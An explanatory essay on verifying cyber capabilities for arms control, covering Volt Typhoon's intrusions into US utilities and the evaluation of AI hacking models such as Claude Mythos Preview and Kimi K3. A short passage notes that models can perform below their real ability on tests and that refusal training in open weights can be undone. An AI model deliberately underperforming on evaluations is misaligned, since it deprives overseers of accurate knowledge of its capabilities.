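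Littleton happened to be installing sensors made by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment. Dragos saw the intruders using file sharing and remote desktop, two everyday Windows functions, to move between machines close to the control systems. Dragos's case study is partly an advertisement for the sensors, but Lawler also credits the sensors with showing where the intruders had gone. CBS News reported that investigators caught the intruders before they could operate the water plant.

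SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* dates the break-in to February 2023. The FBI's call came at most 290 days later, so the 300 days presumably include some of the time when investigators were watching. Federal officials wanted to study the intruders before expelling them, which left the network exposed for about another month. The utility then rebuilt its network from scratch and isolated the important parts from one another. This ended the intruders' access, though they may still have the documents they copied.

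### Why there may be no weapon to find

In a typical intrusion, according to CISA, the group studies the organisation's network and staff, then enters through a flaw in a device that faces the internet, often using exploit code that anyone can download. It obtains an administrator's password and copies the database that stores every user's password in scrambled form. It probably unscrambles these passwords on its own computers. It can then log in as the staff do and work with the administrative tools already on the machines, which specialists call "living off the land".

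The exploit matters only at the start. Once the intruders have valid passwords, patching the firewall may no longer keep them out.

Sabotage may not require a payload either. Stuxnet carried code written for one plant's centrifuges, but someone logged in as a waterworks engineer could stop the pumps with the same command the engineer would use. An investigator would see a genuine account running a genuine program. This might even happen during office hours, since the group sometimes seems to have avoided using stolen passwords outside them.

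In one network, the agencies found a disguised program the group had left for relaying traffic. In another, they found that it had run Mimikatz, the free password-stealing program that also helped NotPetya spread. But CISA says the group rarely uses malware once it is inside a network, and the group also deletes selected log entries. An inspector searching a network like Littleton's for cyber weapons might therefore find only ordinary Windows software.

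### The campaign in 2026

Around the start of 2024, American agencies disrupted the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked routers through which Volt Typhoon had relayed its traffic to hide its origin. The group was already building a replacement. *Silent Train* (2026) describes the replacement, drawing on three years of observation by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen.

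Volt Typhoon now links hijacked home routers, smart devices and office equipment into a chain, uses it against one target, then cleans up and discards it. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*). He put the number of relay devices at any moment at "effectively close to zero".

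Zetter (2026) writes in *Silent Train* that the intruders often spend only hours or minutes inside the target and then erase their tracks. An inspector at the victim's premises might therefore find no intruder on most days, even though someone abroad could still get in with a working password.

Lumen notified hundreds of victims over the three years, including telecoms companies, defence contractors, satellite operators, and water and energy suppliers. The most common locations were Hawaii, California and Texas. Sources cited in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities. Lumen's work helped uncover four zero-days the group had exploited, and probably a fifth, in products that manage many devices or networks from one place. So the group doesn't rely entirely on old flaws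 and stolen passwords, although it may need a zero-day only to get in.

### Why a state cannot declare its access

Under New START, each side could safely declare where its missiles were, because knowing a missile's location does not disable it. If a treaty had required China to list the networks it had entered, and the list had included Littleton's, Lawler could have shut the intruders out. Naming the victim is enough to end access, whereas an inspector has to read an exploit's code to disarm it. The list would also be an admission that China had broken in. And once the utility looked for the weakness that had let the intruders in, every other owner of the same firewall could learn what to fix.

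China has so far come closest to a declaration at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as an admission. Such a hint can serve as a warning without China giving up access to any network, but it is useless as an entry in a treaty database.

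If a state declared only the total number of its footholds, the other side could not check the figure and would start searching for them. The two sides would also need a counting rule, because a single foothold can give access to many companies. Lumen saw Volt Typhoon target managed service providers, which run other companies' computers remotely. A foothold in a provider with 300 customers might count as one or as 300.

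Any total would also go out of date, because victims can unknowingly cut off the group's access when they change passwords or replace equipment. In one case in CISA's advisory, the group probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, presumably to keep its access current. Even the group may not know which stolen passwords still work until it tries them.

Inspecting the attacker's sites would show little, since a unit like this needs only skilled people and ordinary computers. The most incriminating evidence there would be stolen passwords and diagrams of foreign networks, which fit on a memory stick. The records of the break-in are on the victim's machines, unless the intruders have deleted them.

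### Spying or preparing an attack

An account that lets an intruder read the plans of a water system may also let him shut the system down. The access looks the same whether it is meant for spying or sabotage, so analysts have to infer its purpose from the intruders' choice of target and their behaviour.

Tim Haugh, who led the NSA and Cyber Command until April 2025, told CBS News that Littleton offered China no economic gain and no foreign intelligence, so the access could be useful only in a crisis or conflict. Trouble with water or power at home could distract the United States from a war in the Pacific. CISA also relies on the intruders' behaviour. After stealing passwords, they mostly went quiet instead of collecting documents. They also tested whether they could reach control equipment, and in one confirmed case they moved into a control system and could have entered another.

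Other evidence is more ambiguous. Dragos told SecurityWeek that the intruders in Littleton were after operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid. It pointed out that such data would show an attacker where to strike, but an intelligence agency might collect the same data without any plan to attack. Horka told Zetter that the group had taken documents about military operations, and he thinks it is both spying and preparing to attack. An intruder in a port or a phone company could also learn where American forces were heading, which would be valuable intelligence in the crisis that officials fear.

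The argument from the target is therefore strongest for places like Littleton and much weaker for telecoms companies and defence contractors. Even Littleton could have been a target of opportunity. Haugh believes that China probably scans millions of American devices every day, and a search that broad would find unpatched firewalls at places of no particular interest to China.

Confidence in the official view has varied. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, note that in May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Nine months later, the American agencies had high confidence, drawing on their work inside victims' networks. Bamber and Shelley call the campaign espionage, assessed as preparation for disruption, and list it in their repository under data theft and hijacking. In April 2026,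 the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and others named Volt Typhoon in a warning about groups that use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

Preparation for disruption still looks like the best explanation for the intrusions into small utilities. But no Chinese order or plan has become public, and as of early 2024 Dragos had not seen Volt Typhoon disrupt any industrial system. A government could also break into a power company to spy and decide years later to use the same foothold to cut the power.

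A treaty that banned preparation for sabotage but permitted espionage would therefore be very hard to enforce. Violations of a blanket ban on entering the networks of waterworks and power companies would be easier to judge, because investigators can see which network the intruders entered. But such a ban would require states to give up spying on those networks, which they may not want to do.

### Nitro Zeus

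The United States has reportedly prepared in a similar way. *U.S. Had Cyberattack Planned if Iran Nuclear Negotiations Failed* (Sanger and Mazzetti, 2016) describes Nitro Zeus, a plan from the early years of the Obama administration to disable Iran's air defences, its communications and important parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and a conflict followed. The plan involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and tens of millions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *US reportedly planned cyberattack on Iran's air defences and power grid*. The government shelved it after the 2015 nuclear deal.

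The preparations included placing electronic implants in Iranian networks. SC Magazine's *U.S. drew up scenarios for Iran cyberattack in case of military aggression* reports that the implants could both monitor Iran's activities and support an attack. An Iranian engineer who found one would have struggled, like the investigators in Littleton, to tell whether it was meant for spying or attack. The public knows more about the purpose of Nitro Zeus than that of Volt Typhoon because American officials discussed Nitro Zeus with the *New York Times* and the makers of a documentary. If the only evidence had come from Iranian computers, the United States could have called the operation ordinary spying.

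China says the practice continues. In August 2026, its foreign ministry accused the NSA of preparing to disrupt China's National Time Service Center and complained that the United States had never responded to the charge, according to *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry was replying to American accusations about a different Chinese group, and said those accusations lacked evidence.

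### Counting from the victim's side

Because the evidence is in the victim's networks, the victim's government could do the counting. This is an advantage over ordinary arms inspections, which create Coe and Vaynman's dilemma because inspectors learn a rival's secrets. American investigators in Littleton needed only Lawler's permission and saw nothing inside China.

Any count of these intrusions would be a lower bound, because investigators can include only the ones they detect. Littleton learned of its own intrusion from a phone call. When reporters pressed American officials for the total number of victims, the officials said any figure "is likely an underestimate", according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. Horka likewise warns against treating Lumen's findings as a complete count.

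Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake when they can catch only some of them, and investigators could try it on intrusions. Two teams search independently and compare their lists:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of victims each team finds, *m* is the number on both lists, and *N* is the estimated total. Suppose one team finds 200 victims and another finds 150, with 60 in common. The second team found 30 percent of the first team's victims. If it also found 30 percent of all victims, the total is 150 divided by 0.3, or 500, although the two teams together have identified only 290.

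The method works only if being on one list does not make a victim more likely to be on the other. That condition probably doesn't hold for Volt Typhoon. Lumen and the American agencies shared information, and teams that follow the same hijacked routers will tend to find the same victims. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. Networks without sensors or surviving logs might appear on neither list, however many teams searched.

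A rising count is also hard to interpret. Lawler heard of about 200 victims in 2023, and Lumen had notified hundreds by 2026, but the lists may overlap, and many victims have presumably removed the intruders since. Better detection would raise the count even if the number of intrusions stayed the same. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, calls for the United States to build shared visibility into Chinese campaigns, which would probably raise the count at first.

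The count would also have to assign each intrusion to a state. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the web domains of two hacking platforms run by QTFY, a group separate from Volt Typhoon. The Justice Department (2026) says QTFY works for a company in Nanjing and is sponsored by the Chinese state. QTFY's victims included NASA and the Federal Reserve. A total for China would have to include the footholds of QTFY and any similar group, but China disputes that they are its own.

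If a treaty allowed each side 50 footholds, finding 200 attributable to China would show a violation, but finding 30 would not show compliance, because investigators could not know how many they had missed. Publishing the count would also help the intruders, who could compare it with their own list to work out how many footholds remained undiscovered.

### What access means for AI models

When Littleton rebuilt its network, the intruders' foothold there became worthless. An AI model that can find flaws in firewalls, by contrast, keeps that ability when one victim changes its passwords, and its owner can use it against the next network. A developer could also declare that such a model exists, and even let others test it, without making it less capable.

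An AI model, however skilled, cannot stop a city's pumps without access to the systems that control them. An agent told to stop the pumps must find an exploitable flaw or a working password, and the waterworks can shut it out as it would a human intruder. The agent may then find another way in faster than a person could.

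## Claude Mythos Preview: an AI capability that depends on how it is drawn out

Claude Mythos Preview drew more attention in 2026 than any other AI model that can search software for flaws. Its American developer, Anthropic, announced it on 7 April but withheld it from the public because attackers might misuse it, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It instead gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after this programme, Anthropic says it wanted to let defenders fix flaws before other people had similar models.

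The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. They also included a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case study for arms control because its developer has published a great deal about it and outsiders have tested it. The test results depend heavily on how the testers ran the model, so it is hard to say what anyone would write about it in a declaration.

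### From the model's estimate to a patch

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The partners did their own counting. The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are better documented because Anthropic has published a count for each step:

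1. The model reads a project's code, lists suspected flaws and estimates how severe each one is.
2. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again.
3. Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists and reports the flaw to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Some maintainers ask to receive findings before anyone has checked them.
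4. The maintainers write and release a patch.
5. Users install the patch, a step Anthropic does not count.

The November figures in this table come from a dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by its other models.

| Step | High or critical severity, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
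| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

In May, the reviewers agreed with the model in 90.6 percent of cases that a flaw existed, but in only 62.4 percent, or 1,094 cases, that it was of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 suspected flaws and expected nearly 3,900 to be serious. This estimate is right only if the reviewed flaws are typical of the rest.

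Patching flaws takes much longer than finding them. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes May totals, across all severities, of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or 6 percent. By November the share patched had reached 12 percent. The number of flaws found is therefore decent evidence of the model's capability, but a poor measure of how much it has improved security.

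Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought the low number of patches was odd and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic argues that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so it normally waits up to 90 days.

Anthropic lets outsiders check some of its claims later. It first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding, then the details once the waiting period is over, as a state might do with its exploits. By November this ledger had 7,349 entries. VulnCheck, a security company that examined an earlier version, found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the list can go out of date without Anthropic doing anything. The ledger's dates also come from Anthropic's own records.

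### Tests by outsiders

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, or practice networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the office computers. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

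The ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them on writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months).

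Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a leap in *finding* flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

Later models have improved on Mythos Preview by smaller steps. On a complete-attack test from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7 percent. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, does at least as well as Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. Anthropic has also widened access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that customers of its code-scanning product could use Mythos 5.

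### What happened with curl

The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone with access to the model ran for him in May. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

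Curl was an unusually hard test, as Stenberg acknowledged. Other AI tools had already found the easier bugs and led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg also expected researchers to find more flaws by prompting existing models in new ways.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them significant enough that the team brought the release forward. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported another 45 issues. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five of these as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. By then, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The May scan did not miss all 81, since some predate it and others may be in newer code, but its single finding was not evidence that curl was almost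 free of flaws.

The November results also support part of Stenberg's complaint. The service correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases, but a vulnerability in only five. His team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so even an accurate count of a model's discoveries depends partly on who judges them.

### One set of weights, many scores

A trained model is a set of numbers called *weights*. The same weights can do well or badly on a test, depending on how testers use them. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can reword the prompt, improve the *harness* (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to work in steps), or let the model work longer. They measure this length in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that the model reads and writes.

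*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured the effect of the harness. It used 41 already patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Each model got the source code, the patch and 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. An automatic grader checked how many of up to 16 stages the model had reached, from running the faulty code to running any code an attacker might choose. The grader used random secret values so that a model could not pass just by claiming success.

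Lee and Brumley ran the models in three set-ups: with the same plain harness, with that harness plus coaching messages during the work, and with the developer's own tool. In the plain harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used one flaw to hijack the program but could not run code of its choice. With OpenAI's tool, it reached the final stage on the same flaw. Coaching helped some models and hurt others.

Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 18 of the 41 flaws in the plain harness. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), gives a total of 21 including the coached runs. Those runs also gave the model three more tries at each flaw, so coaching may not explain the whole increase. The choice of model mattered far more than the harness in this experiment, since none of the other seven public models reached the final stage in any set-up.

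The token budget can matter more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. They used one simple harness and ran each task five times with feedback on the answers and five times without. They also drew on AISI's cyber results for an overlapping set of models.

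| Test | Increase in token budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | Average gain of 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | Average gain of 11.9 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | Average gain of 0.3 points |
| AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks | Up to 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |

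The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so these averages are rough. "Still improving" is also a modest standard, since it requires a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. But even with 50 million tokens, the cyber tests did not show the most that any of the ten models could do. Scores also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit new answers multiplied their score by 1.39 without feedback, and by 2.03 when the testers told them whether each answer was right.

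A developer may keep a model's name after further training changes its weights. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The difference between three and six successes out of ten could be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI found that some people who thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview were relying on tests of the earlier version.

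### One model declared at two levels

Suppose a treaty requires each state to declare any model that solves at least 20 percent of an agreed set of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on an experiment with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. It gives the example of a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 percent with 50 million. Joining those two points gives

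s = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(T / 2)

Here *s* is the success rate in percent and *T* is the budget in millions of tokens. A developer that tests with 10 million tokens gets 17.5 percent and truthfully reports that the model is below the limit. Another developer tests the same weights with 50 million tokens, gets 30 percent, and has to declare the model. The model crosses the limit at about 14 million tokens.

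The example is invented, but AISI measured a similar effect. About 8 percent of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so a serious developer could afford to test properly, and an attacker could afford the same budget.

The treaty would also need a rule for repeated attempts. Mythos Preview's first version finished The Last Ones in 30 percent of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

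1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

Either figure could go into a declaration. The lower one may be fairer for a real network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders. The figure also depends on which successes are counted. In ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks by using the intended flaw, and on 226 when successes using other flaws are included.

### What the score leaves out

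A test can prove that a capability is present. If a model takes control of V8 in front of witnesses, they have no reasonable doubt that it can. But if the model fails, they learn only that it failed with that prompt, harness and budget. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, unlike a count of re-entry vehicles.

Long operations are especially hard to rule out. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A test that stops at 100 million tokens is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could carry out an attack lasting weeks.

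Tests can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. AISI limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

A declared score can also become too low without a new training run. The developer might write a better harness, a user might find a better prompt, or cheaper computing might allow larger budgets. Unlike a count of missiles, a test result from March could be wrong by June even if the weights had not changed.

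Developers who want to avoid restrictions can test a model with a small budget and a plain harness, stop after the first failure and report the result honestly. Models can also perform below their real ability on tests.

### How far better testing helps

Standard tests would remove much of this freedom. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores for a range of budgets, describing the test conditions, and comparing models at equal budgets. A treaty could go further and prescribe the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens. The result would still understate what the models can do, but New START's counting rule also understated how many warheads bombers could carry.

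However, the bomber rule was equally inaccurate from year to year, but newer AI models gain more than older ones from large token budgets. A test with a fixed budget would therefore understate the newest models' capabilities most. AISI found that the latest models scored even higher when it allowed them more than 100 million tokens.

Negotiators could allow for this by setting the limit below the level they fear. In the example above, a margin of 27 percentage points would cover five doublings of the budget, a 32-fold increase. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that the gains from extra tokens diminish and eventually level off, which supports the idea of a finite margin. But a margin based on today's methods might not cover next year's harness, and a very wide one would put ordinary programming models that thousands of companies use over the limit.

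Joint testing by governments would address the problem of developers who don't try very hard to draw out a model's capabilities. AISI tested Mythos Preview itself instead of relying on Anthropic's results, and rival governments could each bring secret tasks so that developers couldn't train for them. The tests would not make the model less capable, but inspectors would still need some assurance that the developer is using the version they tested. With these measures, states could probably compare the models they submit fairly well, but they could not set a reliable upper limit on what those models can do.

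### Repair and attack need the same ability

To get a flaw fixed, a researcher has to find it and convince the maintainers that it is real, usually by writing an input that triggers it. An attacker also has to find the flaw and trigger it, and then has to turn the triggering input into a working exploit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) therefore lists the similarity of offence and defence among the traits of cyber conflict.

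With Mythos Preview, even the later step of writing exploits helps defenders. Epoch AI thinks the model raises fewer false alarms partly because it can write exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. For wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, the model built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The exploit showed the maintainers how serious the flaw was, and they have since patched it. Before the patch, a thief could have used the same exploit to rob the bank's customers.

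A treaty that capped a model's ability to find flaws would therefore also limit how many Mozilla could fix. Training a model to find flaws but not exploit them would make its reports less reliable, and an attacker could finish the exploit by other means. Anthropic instead restricts who may use the ability. Since October 2026 it has offered security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work. Like the rules on Cobalt Strike, these restrictions rely on knowing the user's purpose, which nobody can learn from the weights.

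The defensive work also produces something close to a stockpile. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had sent maintainers reports on only 1,862 of them after review. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates, or flaws that Anthropic reported directly, and most are probably far less useful than a finished exploit. Still, outside estimates put the US government's stock of zero-days at about 20 to 200, while Anthropic, a private company, has a list of thousands of flaws that it compiled in order to fix them.

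### Models kept for internal use

Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement and had found thousands of zero-days with it. Several partners had been using it too. An outsider who listed the world's AI models on 1 April would have missed it.

The outsider would also have had trouble guessing Mythos Preview's ability from the models on sale. In Lee and Brumley's plain harness, Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight public models reached it on any. Someone who tested only public models would have concluded that AI could not yet write such exploits. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was finishing a similar restricted model, also for a small group of companies.

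A developer can benefit from a model without selling it, by using it to search for flaws or write software, and outsiders see only a data centre at work. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview, partly to recruit defenders, but an intelligence agency with such a model would have good reason to keep it secret. A treaty could require states to declare internal models, but inspectors can test only the models they know about. Even a complete list of developers' models would not show who else had copied the weights.

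## Kimi K3: an AI capability as a file anyone can copy

Anthropic keeps the weights of its models secret, so anyone who wanted a copy of Mythos Preview would have to steal it. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, gave away the weights of its best model, Kimi K3, which makes it an *open-weight* model. Customers could use Kimi K3 from 16 July 2026, and from 27 July anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

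Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Most of them belong to small networks called experts. Only a few experts are used for each token, so the model produces it with about 104 billion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from any business that hosts models for others and takes in more than $20 million in a year. That protects Moonshot's income, but an intelligence agency would be very unlikely to ask for permission to use the model.

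### What the tests found

Four days before the weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It relied on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, two of the tests that others had already used on Mythos Preview.

K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But it never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but K3's safeguards did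 not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Others were already getting stronger results from the model. The Stack reported that Chaofan Shou, a cofounder of Fuzzland, and other researchers said agents running on K3 had found 19 zero-days in Redis, a widely used database, in 90 minutes, and had turned one into a working exploit in 27 minutes. They used 32 agents in parallel, according to Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber*.

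Redis shipped seven security releases on 23 July. Its reply, *Security update* (Means, 2026), disputed that the finds were new. The published material documented only three flaws, and other researchers had already reported all three to Redis. These were rediscoveries, but Redis users were still at risk because the open-source versions were unpatched when the exploits appeared.

The Redis exploits let an attacker run commands remotely, which K3 had failed to achieve on any flaw in ExploitBench. The two results are compatible, because Chrome's V8 engine, which ExploitBench tests, is probably a harder target than Redis, and 32 agents working together may get further than a single attempt in a standard test. As with Mythos Preview, the result depended on elicitation.

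### How long the best closed models stay ahead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as an open-weight model on a general index of ability to when the open-weight model's weights came out. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). That model was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December.

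The gap in cyber capability looks wider. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI found in October that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, before AISI could test K3, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

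Epoch AI's figure may already be too high, because it predates K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from that model's training data to limit misuse. The model still solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 33.3 percent for K3. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. But Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger than comparisons of public models suggest.

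A treaty that restrained only the leading closed developers might therefore delay the spread of a hacking capability by about half a year. To delay it longer, the treaty would also have to cover companies that publish weights, and restrain them before publication. Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but the copies on other people's disks would remain. AISI notes that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the file can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, but it lowered K3.1 Pro's performance by less than ten percentage points, and somebody else could train the missing skill back in.

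### Why one patch does not disarm a model

Anyone can copy a weights file as perfectly as an exploit, but the two age very differently.

Redis's patches blocked the exploits for two of the flaws, but K3 could still search Redis or other programs for more. A day after the patches, the researchers said they could break the newest version too. They may have used the third documented flaw, which Redis had not yet fixed in its open-source edition, so their claim is weak evidence that K3 had found a new flaw.

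Patches can even help a model write exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have required only one click from the victim.

A model does lose value, mainly because of what other people do. If defenders search a program with a newer model and install the fixes, an attacker who later searches it with an older model will find fewer flaws. The three Redis flaws are a mild example, since others had reported them before Shou's team published. By Raschka's method, K3 was 224 days behind the best closed models by 3 December. But it could still do everything it had done in July, and many organisations take months to install patches.

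The owner can also improve an old model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training added at the end. The extra training raised the exploit score from 33.3 to 81 percent in about three months. BUSBY's developers could adapt an exploit to a new version of the same program, but not to other programs. A declared stock of zero-days tends to shrink between inspections, whereas a declared model may become much more dangerous and inspectors would still count one model.

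### Running one copy, and a thousand

The file is useless without hardware to run it, and here models differ most from other cyber tools. A model's weights normally have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in a compact format of about four bits each, so

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

The actual file is 1,560 gigabytes, presumably because it also holds scaling factors and some parts that need more precision. The hardware listed for K3 is a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips, each with up to 288 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,560 by 288 gives 5.4, so the weights alone need six chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and these servers come with eight chips.

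| | An exploit on a laptop | One running copy of K3 | A thousand running copies of K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File on disk | Often under a megabyte | 1,560 gigabytes | 1,560 gigabytes, since all can load the same file |
| Memory for the weights | Negligible | 1,560 gigabytes | 1.56 million gigabytes |
| AI chips | None | 8 | 8,000 |
| Electricity | About 50 watts | About 14 kilowatts | About 14 megawatts, plus cooling |

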